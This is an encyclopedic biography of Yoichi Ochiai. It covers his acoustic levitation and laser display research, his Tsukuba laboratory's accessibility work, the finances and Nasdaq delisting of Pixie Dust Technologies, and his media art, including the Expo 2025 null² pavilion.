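# Yoichi Ochiai: media artist, University of Tsukuba professor and entrepreneur

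## Education, doctoral research and the laboratory at Tsukuba

Yoichi Ochiai (落合陽一, born September 1987) is a Japanese computer scientist, media artist, company founder and broadcaster. He runs a laboratory at the University of Tsukuba, makes media art (art made with, and often about, technical media such as displays, sound systems and software) and produced one of the pavilions at Expo 2025 in Osaka. He connects nearly all of this work to digital nature, a future environment in which computation is so widespread that people no longer separate the natural from the artificial, or the material from the virtual. Computers in this environment are part of the surroundings, like fields and rivers, and no longer just tools that people pick up.

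Ochiai studied for his first degree at the University of Tsukuba from April 2007 to March 2011, then took two more at the University of Tokyo. The dates come from his Tsukuba staff record, *落合 陽一*, and the supervisors and thesis titles come from his laboratory's profile, the Digital Nature Group's *Yoichi Ochiai*. His undergraduate project under Teiichi Nishioka was a programmable interface that shows its own internal state. His 2010 journal paper on a breadboard, a plugboard for prototyping circuits, that makes its voltages visible gives an idea of what that meant in practice.

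For his master's degree (April 2011 to March 2013), Ochiai moved to the Tokyo laboratory of Jun Rekimoto, who works in human-computer interaction, the field that designs and tests the ways people use computers. Rekimoto is also a senior fellow at Sony's research laboratory, and the University of Tokyo has since made him professor emeritus, according to Sony CSL's *Senior Fellow* (2026). Ochiai wrote his master's thesis on displays that change their physical shape. He stayed with Rekimoto for a doctorate in interdisciplinary information studies, which he began in April 2013 and finished in about two years with the thesis "Graphics by Computational Acoustic Fields". A Japanese doctorate normally takes three years, and according to the laboratory's profile his was the first early completion in the school's history. The profile gives the end date as May 2015, while the university gives it as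 April. During his studies he also held a fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science and an internship at Microsoft Research in the United States.

### Floating beads on sound

Ochiai's doctoral work was on acoustic levitation, which uses the pressure of sound waves to hold a small object in the air. The technique was decades old, but earlier levitators sent the sound vertically and could move a particle only up and down. *Three-dimensional Mid-air Acoustic Manipulation by Ultrasonic Phased Arrays* (Ochiai, Hoshi and Rekimoto, 2013) described a levitator that worked with the beam at any angle and moved the particle in three dimensions. The journal version (Ochiai, Hoshi and Rekimoto, 2014), published in May 2014, added one more particle size and a fuller account of the hardware.

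Two equal sound waves travelling in opposite directions add up to a standing wave, a pattern that stays in place. At its pressure nodes the two waves always cancel and the air pressure barely changes. Midway between the nodes, at the antinodes, the pressure swings hardest. A bead much smaller than the wavelength drifts to a node and stays there. The usual theory, which goes back to a 1962 paper by L. P. Gor'kov, expresses this as a potential energy for each unit of the bead's volume, and the bead slides downhill in it:

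$$U = \frac{(gA)^2}{\rho_0 c^2}\left[(1-\gamma)\cos^2\theta - B\sin^2\theta\right], \qquad \theta = \frac{2\pi z}{\lambda}$$

Here *z* is the distance along the beam, measured from an antinode, λ is the wavelength, *A* is the strength of the sound, and ρ₀ and *c* are the density of air and the speed of sound in it. *B* depends on the bead's density relative to the air's, and γ on its relative compressibility. The factor *g* is 1 on the beam's centre line and decreases to the sides. With the paper's values for polystyrene in air, *B* is about 1.5 and γ is nearly zero, so the part in square brackets falls from +1 at an antinode to −1.5 at a node, which is why beads collect at nodes.

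The paper's main contribution is its use of the sideways force. At a node the energy is negative, and it is most negative where *g* is largest, so a bead that drifts off the centre line is pulled back. This pull is weaker than the force along the beam, and earlier designs did not rely on it. Ochiai and colleagues calculated that with two arrays at full power, it could hold up a solid with a density of up to 5,000 kg per cubic metre. Their calculation used a density of 1,000 for polystyrene, and the foam beads they floated are far lighter, so the beam can hold them up even when it is horizontal.

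Timing does the moving. An ultrasonic phased array is a grid of small ultrasound emitters, each with its own controllable delay; the arrays in the paper had 285 emitters in a 170 mm square, all running at 40 kHz. For the waves to pile up at one point they have to arrive there together, so an emitter farther from the point must fire earlier. Take the paper's figure of 340 metres per second for the speed of sound. The wavelength is 340 ÷ 40,000 metres, or 8.5 mm, and the nodes lie half of that apart, a little over 4 mm, which agrees with the spacing the authors saw between floating beads. An emitter 10 mm farther from the focus than its neighbour must fire 0.010 ÷ 340 seconds earlier, which is about 29 microseconds. (The tone repeats every 25 microseconds, so once everything is running a shift of about 4 does the same job.)

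Two such arrays face each other and focus on the same point, forming a short standing wave around it. To move a bead, the computer sends new coordinates for the focus, the driving board calculates new delays, and the standing wave reappears slightly to one side with the bead still in its node. The focus moves in steps of about half a millimetre, up to a thousand times a second. The full rig had four arrays around a space 520 mm on a side, so that two beams crossed. Beads at the nodes of both beams stayed steadier than beads in a single beam.

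Ochiai and colleagues levitated only small, light objects: foam beads 0.6, 1 and 2 mm across and, less systematically, a feather and droplets of alcohol and of a colloidal solution. To test how firmly the beads were held, they shook them one at a time, 15 mm to either side, at increasing frequencies, and timed how long each stayed up, averaging five trials. The 0.6 mm beads withstood harder shaking than the 2 mm ones. A bead could come within 60 mm of an array before it dropped, and one moving at right angles to the beams fell about 330 mm from the centre.

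The node spacing also limits how large an object can fit. Ochiai and his co-authors hoped to widen the spacing from 4 to 8 mm with 25 kHz emitters, although the speed of sound they used gives 6.8 mm, and they knew that their 25 kHz arrays produced much less force.

In a related paper, "Pixie Dust", presented at the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH in 2014, Ochiai, Hoshi and Rekimoto used the method to make pictures, with floating particles as the dots. Ochiai traces digital nature to this work. In the Tsukuba Institute for Advanced Research's August 2025 interview, *A Fulfilling Life in Harmony with Digital Nature*, he recalled wanting to make something that is both image and matter. He said that after setting up his laboratory in 2015, he began to abstract that wish into a research theme, which his books then developed. A picture made of levitated beads is literally both image and matter,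 but no levitation experiment could settle whether the new view of nature he drew from it is right.

### Drawing in the air with a laser

*Fairy Lights in Femtoseconds* (2015), published in a graphics journal in February 2016, describes a way to form pictures using only air, without beads. Ochiai, Hoshi and Rekimoto wrote it with Kota Kumagai, Satoshi Hasegawa and Yoshio Hayasaki.

A femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second. A laser pulse lasting a few dozen or a few hundred femtoseconds is intense enough, when focused, to knock electrons off air molecules, creating a plasma that gives off a dot of light at that spot. Small motorised mirrors could position these dots by steering the beam from point to point, or a spatial light modulator, a panel that turns the beam into a hologram, could focus it in several places at once.

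They tried two lasers. One fired up to 1,000 pulses a second, each lasting 30 to 100 femtoseconds and carrying up to 7 millijoules. The other fired up to 200,000 a second, each lasting 269 femtoseconds and carrying at most 50 microjoules, less than a hundredth as much. The displays produced 4,000 and 200,000 dots per second respectively. Each strong pulse therefore made four dots, which fits the hologram method, and each weak pulse made one. If a picture needs redrawing 25 times a second to look steady, the strong laser can draw 160 dots per picture, enough for only a very simple image, and the fast one can draw 8,000.

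Ochiai and his co-authors wanted people to be able to put a finger into the image. They chose femtosecond pulses partly because the plasma is safer than the kind made by longer, nanosecond pulses, though the lasers are still powerful. Research on this approach continues in *Galvanometer Mirror Based Femtosecond-Laser Volumetric Displays* (November 2026), which uses moving mirrors and cites Fairy Lights along with a "fist-sized" aerial display that Hayasaki worked on.

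### Levitation from one side

The weakness of the 2013 rig is that the bead floats inside a box of loudspeakers. Within two years, Marzo, Seah and colleagues (2015) showed in *Holographic acoustic elements for manipulation of levitated objects* that an array on one side is enough if the emitters' timing shapes the sound into a trap. Like earlier traps, these still hold the bead in a quiet spot surrounded by loud sound.

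Ochiai's group has now broken that rule by levitating a bead where the sound is loudest. *Mid-Air Single-Sided Acoustic Levitation in High-Pressure Regions...* (Koroyasu, Stone and colleagues, 2025) describes the work, which *Physical Review Letters* published in August 2026. The first of its six authors, Yusuke Koroyasu, is at Tsukuba's graduate school, and Ochiai is third. Two others are at the University of Bristol, and Hoshi is again a co-author, this time from Ochiai's company.

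A flat, upward-facing array of 256 emitters produces the beam, again at 40 kHz. Delays between the emitters send the waves inward at a fixed angle, like the sides of a cone, so that they meet all along the centre line and form a long, thin core of high pressure. High pressure pushes a dense bead away, while the motion of the air draws it toward the places where the air moves fastest. In a travelling beam, unlike a standing wave, pressure and motion both peak on the centre line, and the pull is stronger than the push if the cone is narrow enough (under 26.8 degrees for an ideal beam and a foam bead). The beam also pushes the bead upward, and the bead comes to rest where that upward force equals its weight.

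A foam bead 1.5 mm across stayed up for the full 60 seconds in all 15 trials, at an average height of 220 mm. Changing the beam's tilt and cone angle moved beads to heights between 141 and 397 mm. A conventional one-sided trap on the same equipment reached 67 mm. The researchers also floated a dried tea leaf, and kept a bead in the air above a 50 mm cube in the beam's path, since this kind of beam re-forms behind an obstacle.

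The trade-off is lower precision. In those trials the bead moved up and down over nearly 28 mm, while the 2013 rig could place its focus to within half a millimetre. The two papers measured different things, but the gap is wide enough to make the new trap a poor choice for drawing sharp images. *Micro/Nanoscale Acoustic Manipulation*, a review from September 2026, describes a similar trade-off across the field, where one-sided arrays offer larger workspaces and systems with several axes offer more force and stability.

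Koroyasu and colleagues' model of the sound's force alone put the bead at 192 mm. Adding the faint wind that the ultrasound stirs up gave a range of 207 to 249 mm, which covers the observed height. The bead also hopped between separate levels about 4.26 mm apart, where the model had only one. That distance is half a wavelength, the spacing of the nodes in a standing wave, and an echo from the ceiling probably caused it. In a simple model, an echo of less than 1% of the beam's strength, from a ceiling about a metre and a half above the array, was enough to produce such levels. They could not explain why the trap is steadier than a focused beam, when the calculated sideways forces are about the same.

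### The posts at Tsukuba and Tokyo

Ochiai went back to Tsukuba as an assistant professor in May 2015 and started the Digital Nature Group, the laboratory he still runs. He advised the university's president from April 2017 to March 2019. In December 2017 he became an associate professor and took charge of a research platform that his company funded at the university. Since June 2020 he has directed the university's Research and Development Center for Digital Nature. He has also held visiting professorships at several art and design schools.

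ITmedia NEWS, in *落合陽一氏、筑波大学の教授に昇任 准教授就任から約8年半* (2026), reported Ochiai's promotion to professor on the day it took effect, 1 April 2026. The University of Tsukuba record, last updated in September 2026, gives his title as "professor" but still shows the associate professorship as current in its career list, and many other profiles do not yet show the promotion. The April date is consistent with the August 2025 interview, where he is still an associate professor, and with the Digital Nature Group's *ABOUT / CONTACT*, which now lists him as professor alongside two assistant professors, Tatsuki Fushimi and Jingjing Li. According to the same page, applicants for the doctoral course should already have written a full paper in English, and every student must be able to talk about their research for at least five minutes each week.

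He is an associate professor in the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Frontier Sciences, as the university's page *OCHIAI Yoichi* confirms. ITmedia reported that he would keep teaching there after the promotion under a cross-appointment, which lets one person hold posts at two institutions. Neither university's page gives a starting date, but *Yoichi Ochiai*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, says he took on a further post in 2025, which may well be this one.

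### Accessibility, and people working with AI

The group now works on more than waves and lasers. A University of Tsukuba research sheet from 2021 lists among the group's aims the use of intelligent systems to help with physical and cognitive disabilities. The main project in this area has been xDiversity (read "cross-diversity"), which Ochiai leads under CREST, a programme of the Japan Science and Technology Agency. Its official title describes the aim of bringing AI-supported technology for sight, hearing and touch out of the laboratory and into a more inclusive society. Ochiai's own profile text, from about 2019, dates the CREST funding from fiscal 2017 and adds that he founded an association of the same name in 2018 to put the results to use.

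xDiversity very probably received about ¥96 million from the agency through two grants in the University of Tsukuba record. The first, which carries the CREST name, was ¥30.16 million for 2017 to 2019, and the second was ¥66.3 million from April 2019. Both are titled "intelligent technology combining waves and digital fabrication" and neither mentions xDiversity, but the dates, agency and programme match. Three smaller grants from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, for work on displays, fabrication and human-machine collaboration, add another ¥23 million.

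The accessibility projects are varied. The University of Tsukuba's undated poster *落合陽一 Yoichi OCHIAI* includes a self-driving wheelchair. The Digital Nature Group's publication list includes a starting signal that deaf and hard-of-hearing sprinters can feel, and a form of kickboxing that the researchers designed together with a person who has low vision. The group's *DNG in CHI* (2026) announces a ring-shaped camera for people who explore things by touch.

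In 2025 Kengo Tanaka, Ayaka Tsutsui and Ochiai published a comparative evaluation of tactile graphics made with the help of generative AI. Tactile graphics are pictures that people read with their fingers, and making them is slow, skilled work. The evaluation took the point of view of totally blind professionals who supervise such graphics. They are well placed to judge them, because a sighted designer can easily approve a raised picture that makes no sense by touch. The paper is only five pages long, so its findings are best treated as preliminary.

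Several of the group's newer studies are about how people interact with AI. The Digital Nature Group's *DNG in AHs* (2026) presents OnomaCompass, a web tool that links onomatopoeia (here, words whose sound suggests a feel) with images of textures. It is meant for designers who can sense a surface but struggle to describe it. Chunpi Hsieh and colleagues studied how international students in Japan use AI to deal with everyday difficulties, and their work won an honourable mention at a conference in Okinawa, according to the Digital Nature Group's *Augmented Humans 2026 Conference Best Poster Honorable Mention* (2026).

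The oddest of them is a tournament in which secondary-school pupils built "digital humans" and set them to debate each other. A Japanese television channel reported on the tournament in August 2025, and the Digital Nature Group's *Yoichi Ochiai* page links to it. A research poster on the same format followed in September 2026, and the group's *DNG at IVA* (2026) gives the background. People tend to feel that an AI they have built is theirs, but they feel less responsible for what it does when it acts on its own. The researchers wanted to know how those two tendencies interact. A debate is a good way to provoke both, because the person who designed the debater cannot step in once it starts to argue.

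## Pixie Dust Technologies: founding, stock listing and withdrawal

Ochiai co-founded Pixie Dust Technologies to turn research on waves and interfaces into products. The company shares its name with the 2014 levitation paper. His co-founders were Takayuki Hoshi, who worked with him on the levitation, and Taiichiro Murakami, a former management consultant at Accenture. The company's *Form 20-F*, the annual report it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2024, dates the founding to 2017, and the company's *About Us* gives the month as May.

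Two other records give earlier dates. The University of Tsukuba lists Ochiai as the company's representative director, an officer with legal power to act for it, since February 2015. Incubate Fund, an early investor, gives January 2015 as the date of establishment on its page *Pixie Dust Technologies*. The most likely explanation is that Ochiai ran an earlier venture under the same name. The Japanese company that later sold shares to the public dates from 2017. Murakami and a director from Incubate Fund joined it that June, and Hoshi left a post at the University of Tokyo to become its head of research in October.

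Investors put in about ¥600 million that month, about ¥4 billion in a second round that the company dates to May 2018, and about ¥2.2 billion in 2022, for a total of roughly ¥6.8 billion before the stock listing.

### A company platform inside the university

In December 2017, Ochiai became an associate professor and took charge of a research platform based on a special joint research contract between Pixie Dust Technologies and the University of Tsukuba. According to the company's *代表取締役CEO落合が世界経済フォーラムのヤング・グローバル・リーダーズ2022に選出されました* (2022), the company founded the platform and appointed him to run it. The company's timeline dates the contract to May 2018, but a release from Shibaura Institute of Technology (2024) and Tsukuba's record both give December 2017. The project ended in November 2022, according to Tsukuba's record.

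Besides funding the platform, the company began renting a 59-square-metre laboratory room from the university in December 2019. In return, it got access to research and, very probably, the inventions. When Pixie Dust Technologies works with another company, each side normally keeps what it invents alone, and they share what they invent together. With some universities, however, Pixie Dust Technologies keeps sole ownership of the inventions and gives the university warrants, which are rights to buy its shares later at a set price. The annual report does not identify those universities, but it names Tsukuba and Tohoku as the main academic partners.

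This is a cheap way for a young company to buy inventions, and it avoids shared patents, where a co-owner may have to agree before anyone else can get a licence. The university takes more risk, because warrants are worth something only if the shares rise above the set price and someone is willing to buy them.

Ochiai also had an obvious conflict of interest, because he ran both the laboratory that made inventions and the company that stood to own them. Their interests could differ over, for instance, when to publish or what a patent was worth. The company defends this arrangement by arguing that new technology does not change how people live unless somebody connects the laboratory with the people who have the problem and keeps working until there is a product.

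### Captions for people with hearing loss

VUEVO, the company's device for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, took that route. It began as research on glasses that show speech as subtitles, done by a doctoral student in Ochiai's laboratory who was born with hearing loss. Pixie Dust Technologies acquired the research in 2019, interviewed more than 100 deaf and hard-of-hearing people, and developed the system with the drug maker Sumitomo Pharma from 2021 to 2023.

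With a plain transcript of a meeting, a deaf participant has to guess who is talking. The VUEVO microphone sits on the table, picks up sound from all sides and works out where each voice comes from. A screen then shows the words in the direction of the speaker. Systems usually find a sound's direction by comparing when it reaches each of several microphones, which is the timing principle of the phased array in reverse. The company keeps its method for separating voices a trade secret.

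The microphone went on sale in March 2023, initially to businesses. A transparent screen followed in August 2024, with subtitles on both sides so that two people can read them face to face. The screen applies captioning research from Ochiai's university group, according to Shibaura Institute of Technology, which tried out both devices that year. Subtitle glasses were still a prototype. Small errors build up as the wearer's neck moves, until the subtitles point the wrong way, and the company has written software to correct for this.

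The annual report gives test results for some of the other products but none for VUEVO's accuracy. The interviews were useful for the design but do not measure how well VUEVO works. Revenue from VUEVO fell from ¥90 million to ¥64 million in its first full year on sale. The earlier ¥90 million probably came largely from development fees, since the microphone had been on sale for less than two months when that year's accounts closed.

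### Panels that absorb sound by their shape

iwasemi, a range of wall panels that went on sale in July 2022, sold better. Glass wool absorbs sound because air loses energy as it rubs against the fibres. An iwasemi panel is a hard shell with small holes that lead into hollow channels. At certain pitches the air in a channel resonates, rushing in and out of the holes, and friction uses up the energy.

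A simple channel closed at one end resonates when it is a quarter of a wavelength long. At 1,000 Hz that is about 8.5 cm, which would make a panel far too thick for most office walls. The company's patents describe channels of different lengths that bend behind the surface, so a thin panel can absorb a range of pitches. Because the absorption comes from the channels' shape, the panels can be made from almost any material. One model uses recycled resin, and another is translucent and made from plant-based plastic.

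Pixie Dust Technologies compared a 25 mm prototype panel with glass wool of the same thickness. At 1,000 Hz, the prototype absorbed 91% of the sound that hit it head-on, while the glass wool absorbed 48%. The test followed an international standard, but designers can choose the frequency at which a resonant panel absorbs best, so a good result at one frequency is weak evidence about the others. A trial in a large company's meeting room is more useful to a buyer. The panels cut reverberation there by about 40% between 500 and 1,000 Hz, a range that covers much of the human voice, but the trial did not compare them with ordinary panels in the same room.

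Sales rose from 9,706 panels (about 3,800 square metres) in the year to April 2023 to 33,635 (about 13,400 square metres) in the year to April 2024. The furniture maker Itoki manufactures the original hexagonal model under licence.

### A scalp device and a speaker

SonoRepro is the product closest to the levitation research. It looks like a shower head and focuses ultrasound on the scalp, so the user feels a vibration although the emitters never touch the skin. Pixie Dust became interested in hair after experiments on mice, and ran a clinical study with Angfa, a hair-care company. Eleven healthy young men started the study and one dropped out. The participants received ultrasound on one side of the head for 20 minutes a week over 16 weeks, with the other side left untreated for comparison.

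The treated side had a larger share of hairs in the growth phase, but hair length and thickness, which a customer would notice, did not differ significantly. The men used a prototype larger than the device on sale. A later 12-week study used SonoRepro itself, together with a scalp lotion, and found thicker hair than in a control group. These studies are not enough to show that the device helps with hair loss, and the company does not claim that it does. It sells SonoRepro as a personal care product, so it does not have to go through the approval process for medical devices. It sold 1,432 units in the year to April 2023 and 1,545 the year after.

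The biggest earner is a speaker called kikippa, which makes the loudness of television sound pulse 40 times a second, the rhythm of a type of brain activity called gamma waves. The company developed it with the drug maker Shionogi and makes no claim that it improves thinking or memory. Yet one of their joint patents covers a "cognitive function improvement system", and the two companies agreed to research cognitive function improvement. Customers could easily infer that the speaker has this benefit.

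### Growing sales and larger losses

The figures below come from Pixie Dust Technologies and are in millions of yen. The KOTOWARI service turns sensor and camera data from building sites into records that contractors can analyse.

| | Year to April 2023 | Year to April 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| kikippa | 170 | 387 |
| SonoRepro | 142 | 199 |
| KOTOWARI | 123 | 166 |
| iwasemi | 57 | 131 |
| VUEVO | 90 | 64 |
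| Total revenue, including other work | 705 | 993 |
| Net loss | 1,965 | 1,975 |

Research paid for by other firms brought in 80% of the company's revenue in the year to April 2022 but 42% two years later, according to CapEdge's copy of the notes to the accounts, *Summary of Significant Accounting Policies*. Products became the larger source of revenue, but they were less profitable. In the year to April 2024, the company's gross margin was about 45% on products, compared with about 90% on services.

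Products also need advertising and sales staff. Selling and administration cost ¥2.16 billion in the year to April 2024, more than twice the revenue and about four times the research budget, which the company had cut by a quarter. Stock Analysis' *Pixie Dust Technologies Income Statement* lists revenue of ¥513 million and a pre-tax loss of ¥759 million for the year to April 2021. Three years later, revenue had nearly doubled and the loss was 2.6 times as large.

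### Fifteen months on Nasdaq

The company raised more money in the United States by selling American depositary receipts (ADRs), certificates traded there that each represented one of its shares. It planned to sell 2 million ADRs at $9 to $10 each, which would have valued the company at $143 million at the midpoint, according to Renaissance Capital's *Japanese consumer and tech company Pixie Dust Technologies files and sets terms* (2023).

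It sold fewer, at the bottom of that range. Pixie Dust Technologies' *Form 6-K Report* records the sale of 1,666,667 ADRs at $9 each. This raised $15 million, but fees and expenses took about a quarter of it, leaving about $11.2 million. Pixie Dust Technologies' *Preliminary Prospectus* (2023) suggests that outside demand was weak. Shionogi had expressed interest in buying up to $5 million of the offering. The manufacturer of kikippa and VUEVO, that manufacturer's parent, and a company linked to an existing shareholder were interested in another $3.1 million between them. None of them had to buy, but if they all bought the full amounts, more than half of the offering went to investors with existing ties to the company.

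Trading began on 1 August 2023, and Ochiai rang the opening bell at a ceremony on 25 August, as Pixie Dust Technologies' *ピクシーダストテクノロジーズ株式会社 Nasdaq MarketSiteにて上場セレモニーを開催* (2023) describes. At the end of April 2024 the company had ¥1.61 billion in cash, and its operations had used ¥2.09 billion in the previous twelve months. At that rate the cash would last about nine months. Its accumulated losses had reached ¥6.36 billion, nearly as much as all its private funding. In its annual report, the company warned of "substantial doubt" that it could stay in business for another year without new money. A bank had just replaced a ¥1 billion loan with a new one of the same size, due in September 2025, which postponed repayment but added no cash. The company also admitted to material weaknesses in its financial controls, caused by a shortage of staff with experience of running a listed company's accounts.

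On 23 October 2024 the board decided to leave Nasdaq. Pixie Dust Technologies' *Notice regarding Plan to Delist American Depositary Receipts from NASDAQ Capital Market* (2024) cites the "substantial cost" of the listing and of US reporting rules. The board wanted to spend the money and staff time on the business instead. This explanation is believable for a company with about 100 workers that had to prepare American-style accounts and build the controls that US law requires.

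Cost was probably not the only reason for the withdrawal, though. The last share price on Stock Analysis is about $0.58, 94% below the offer price. Nasdaq normally requires a price of at least $1, and the company had warned investors months earlier that it could be delisted for failing to meet the exchange's price rule. At 58 cents, the listing was also nearly useless for raising more money. Based on the number of shares outstanding in April 2024, the company would have been worth less than $9 million at that price.

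The first notice gave 15 November as the planned delisting date. Pixie Dust Technologies' *[correction]Notice regarding Plan to Delist American Depositary Receipts from NASDAQ Capital Market* (2024), issued two days after the first, changed the date to 14 November, with trading to stop before that day's session. The last regular trading day was therefore 13 November, although Stock Analysis dates the last trade to 15 November.

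Anyone who still held ADRs after that had no exchange to sell them on, because the shares were not listed anywhere else. Holders could convert their ADRs into ordinary shares, and Pixie Dust Technologies opened a call centre to help those in Japan do this. Foreign investors first needed clearance from the Japanese authorities, which could take 30 days or more. The ADR programme was due to end on 21 January 2025, with any shares still on deposit to be settled under the bank's agreement with holders. The company's duty to file reports with the SEC was due to end on 12 February. Investors who kept their shares would then own part of a private company, with no ready market for the shares and much less information about its performance.

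### The company in 2026

Pixie Dust Technologies had warned that it might not survive, but in mid-2026 it still had its Tokyo head office and its research site in Ibaraki, the prefecture where the university is. It now describes itself as an "incubator" and plans to combine its technology with its partners' ideas for using it. With those partners, it wants to take touchless controls and "new experiences shaped by AI" through to mass production. In 2024 its strategy was to build up its own brands. The new strategy looks closer to how the company made money before the listing, when other firms paid for much of the work. That would suit a business with little cash, since a partner can pay some of the cost of development and sales.

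Ochiai still leads Pixie Dust Technologies, but sources give different titles for him. The University of Tsukuba record, updated in September 2026, lists him as representative director and chairman (代表取締役会長). His World Economic Forum profile lists him as founder and chief executive. The profile is not simply out of date, because it also calls him a professor, which he became only in April 2026. The two titles may well refer to the same job. The company's annual report pairs the Japanese word for chairman with "Chief Executive Officer" and the word for president with "Chief Operating Officer", the post Murakami held. He and Murakami were both representative directors in 2024, so Ochiai shared the legal power to act for the company even then.

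## Media art, awards and the Expo 2025 pavilion

Ochiai became an artist before he ran a laboratory or a company. *PRODUCER*, Digital Nature and Arts' profile of him on the pavilion's website, dates the start to about 2010, when he was still an undergraduate. Much of his early art was also research into displays.

Colloidal Display (2012) uses a thin liquid film, like the wall of a soap bubble, as a projection screen. When the film is still, most of the projector's light goes straight through and the rest reflects in one direction, as from a mirror, so a viewer standing anywhere else sees no picture. Ultrasound makes the film ripple, which scatters the light in many directions and makes the picture visible. Changing the ultrasound changes how widely the light scatters, so the same film can look clear, glossy or matt.

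### Image, mass and folk craft

The film in Colloidal Display is both an object and a picture, and the transition between image and matter has remained Ochiai's main theme. He titled his 2016 solo exhibition in Kuala Lumpur "Image and Matter". A 2019 show in Tokyo and a book of his photographs share the title "Longing for Mass" (質量への憧憬), which he also gives in German as *Sehnsucht nach Masse*. The longing is for things with the weight and texture that a picture on a screen lacks.

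Ochiai's 2025 platinum print *ヌルヌルを質量に保存する Ⅰ* preserves his Expo pavilion, which stood for only six months, in a material form. Platinum printing is an old photographic process in which the image consists of metal in the fibres of the paper and can last for centuries.

He also describes media art as a kind of folk craft. The Japanese folk craft movement, *mingei*, began in the 1920s and prized everyday objects by unnamed makers. Since 2021 Ochiai has held a show every year at the Kusakabe Folk Craft Museum in Takayama. In his statement for the fourth show, *どちらにしようかな ヌル神様の言うとおり*, he argued that media art tends to have weak motifs because new works often come out of new technology and the artist has less time to look for a subject. The annual show gives him a year to look for one, and he said that without it his own motifs might have stayed weak.

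One result of this interest is a portable tea room from 2024, which Ochiai calls "Null-Beni-An" in *Craft × Tech Tohoku Project 2024 Exhibition*. He made it with a weaver of Okitama silk from Yamagata, who supplied cloth dyed with safflower. The room has no pillars. A piece of natural wood in the middle and dyed cords at the four corners connect the top to the bottom, so tension provides much of the support. The name combines "null", the first character of the weaver's surname and the Japanese word for safflower red, and Ochiai concedes that it is half a pun.

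In the summer of 2026 he had an exhibition at the Kirishima Open-Air Museum, on the side of a volcano in Kagoshima, among outdoor works by Yayoi Kusama and Dani Karavan. *この夏は鹿児島・霧島へ！* (2026), in the design magazine Casa BRUTUS, called it his first large show in a long while. The exhibition's title, 天孫帰るってよ？, means roughly "So the heavenly grandson's going home?" In Japanese myth, the sun goddess's grandson came down to earth in these mountains. The wording is probably also a joke about a popular novel with a similarly phrased title, which says that a boy called Kirishima is quitting his school club.

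His most accessible work may be "Digitally Natural – Naturally Digital", a permanent exhibition at Miraikan, the national science museum in Tokyo. He has supervised it since 2019, and the museum reopened it with some new exhibits on 1 April 2026, according to *Miraikan Renews Permanent Exhibition* (2026).

### Prizes, mentions and lists

Ochiai has won awards of quite different kinds. In 2014 he won the jury's grand prize at Laval Virtual, a French virtual-reality fair. The biography in the Yoichi Ochiai Official Portfolio reports five Laval Virtual awards over four consecutive years, but the award table below it lists only the grand prize. He won a World Technology Award in 2015 and an award for best immersive experience at the SXSW festival in Texas in 2019. Japan's education ministry gave him its young scientist award in 2023, and later an award for public communication.

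In 2016 Ochiai received honorary mentions from the Prix Ars Electronica, a long-running Austrian competition for media art, and the STARTS Prize, which the European Union gives for work that joins technology and art. An honorary mention is a distinction below the prize itself, but some of his profiles confuse the two. The award table in his portfolio lists both mentions correctly, while the portfolio's Japanese biography says he won both prizes. Its English biography gets STARTS right but lists Ars Electronica as an award he received. The profile on the pavilion's website lists an "Honor Award" from Ars Electronica and wrongly credits him with a STARTS Prize.

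MIT Technology Review named Ochiai to its Japanese "Innovators Under 35" list in 2021. *Apollo* magazine included him in its "40 Under 40" for art and technology the same year, and the World Economic Forum made him a Young Global Leader in 2022. These selections recognise a person's promise or standing, so they are weak evidence of the quality of any one work.

### A pavilion with a moving skin

In 2020 Ochiai became one of the theme pavilion producers for Expo 2025, the world's fair held in Osaka from 13 April to 13 October 2025. Each of the eight theme pavilions had its own producer. His theme was いのちを磨く, literally "polishing life", which the organisers translated as "Forging Lives". He called his pavilion null², pronounced "nuru-nuru", which is also Japanese for slimy or slippery.

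In programming, "null" marks the absence of a value. Ochiai connects it with emptiness in Buddhism, the idea that nothing has a fixed essence of its own, and particularly with the Heart Sutra's line "form is emptiness, emptiness is form". Digital Nature and Arts' *PAVILION* describes null as "a space where new value can emerge". This plays on two meanings of "value", since a value in a program is a stored number or text rather than a measure of worth.

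In *null²*, a case study published shortly before the Expo closed, Ochiai (2025) presents the pavilion as an answer to the Tower of the Sun, the giant figure Taro Okamoto built for the 1970 Expo in Osaka. Okamoto drew on the art of Japan's prehistoric Jomon period, while Ochiai chose mirrors, which he associates with Shinto shrines and the rice-farming Yayoi period that followed the Jomon. Earlier Expos had mirrored pavilions, including Pepsi's in 1970 and Switzerland's in Dubai, but their mirrors did not move.

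Ochiai had been working on this kind of mirror since 2020. *null^1.6180025* describes a sound sculpture with a skin of stretchable mirror film. He exhibited the sculpture in 2023, and it served as a prototype for the pavilion.

The architecture firm NOIZ drew up the basic design. The builders Fujita and Daiwa Lease worked out the detailed design with NOIZ and the engineers Arup. The pavilion was a two-storey steel building with 655 square metres of floor space, made up of cubes with sides of 2, 4 or 8 metres. These figures come from *２０２５年日本国際博覧会 パビリオン・施設の紹介（No.3）*, a data sheet from 日本建築総合試験所, which checked the building against the regulations.

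A mirror membrane covered the cubes. The design team developed it with Taiyo Kogyo, a maker of tents and membrane roofs, by putting a thin layer of metal on a flexible resin sheet. The membrane reflected 98% of light and could still bend into smooth curves.

The wind moved the membrane without any machinery. Like a drumhead, a stretched sheet has natural frequencies that depend on its size, weight and tension, and at certain wind speeds the membrane swung slowly in and out, bending the reflected sky. For stronger effects, the team put robot arms behind parts of the membrane to push and pull it, and large loudspeakers to shake it with low notes. Cameras let the façade react to people outside. Ochiai's case study describes each cube as controlling its own piece of mirror, but the data sheet lists loudspeakers and robots in only some of the cubes.

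Building law normally requires official approval for a new outer material like this one, but the pavilion was exempt because it was temporary. A permanent building with the same skin would have to meet the normal rules and deal with its effect on the neighbours, so 日本建築総合試験所 expected the Expo to be the only place to see it for some time.

### The room of mirrors

The pavilion contained a theatre with mirrors on the walls, floor and ceiling. The floor was a half-mirror under toughened glass. It reflected about half the light and let much of the rest through, so LEDs underneath could shine up into the room. Light bouncing between the floor and ceiling produced a seemingly endless column of repeated images, but each reflection off the floor lost about half the brightness. After five floor reflections only about 3% was left, so the deepest images came mainly from very bright LEDs in a dark room.

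A movable LED screen about two metres high, which Ochiai calls the monolith, stood in the middle. Above it, robot arms held mirrored cubes made of the same membrane as the façade, which he named the "moving sacred body". Laser sensors tracked where people stood, and software changed the images around them. Many of these images came from Lenia, a mathematical system in which simple rules, applied repeatedly to a grid, produce shapes that glide and pulse like microbes.

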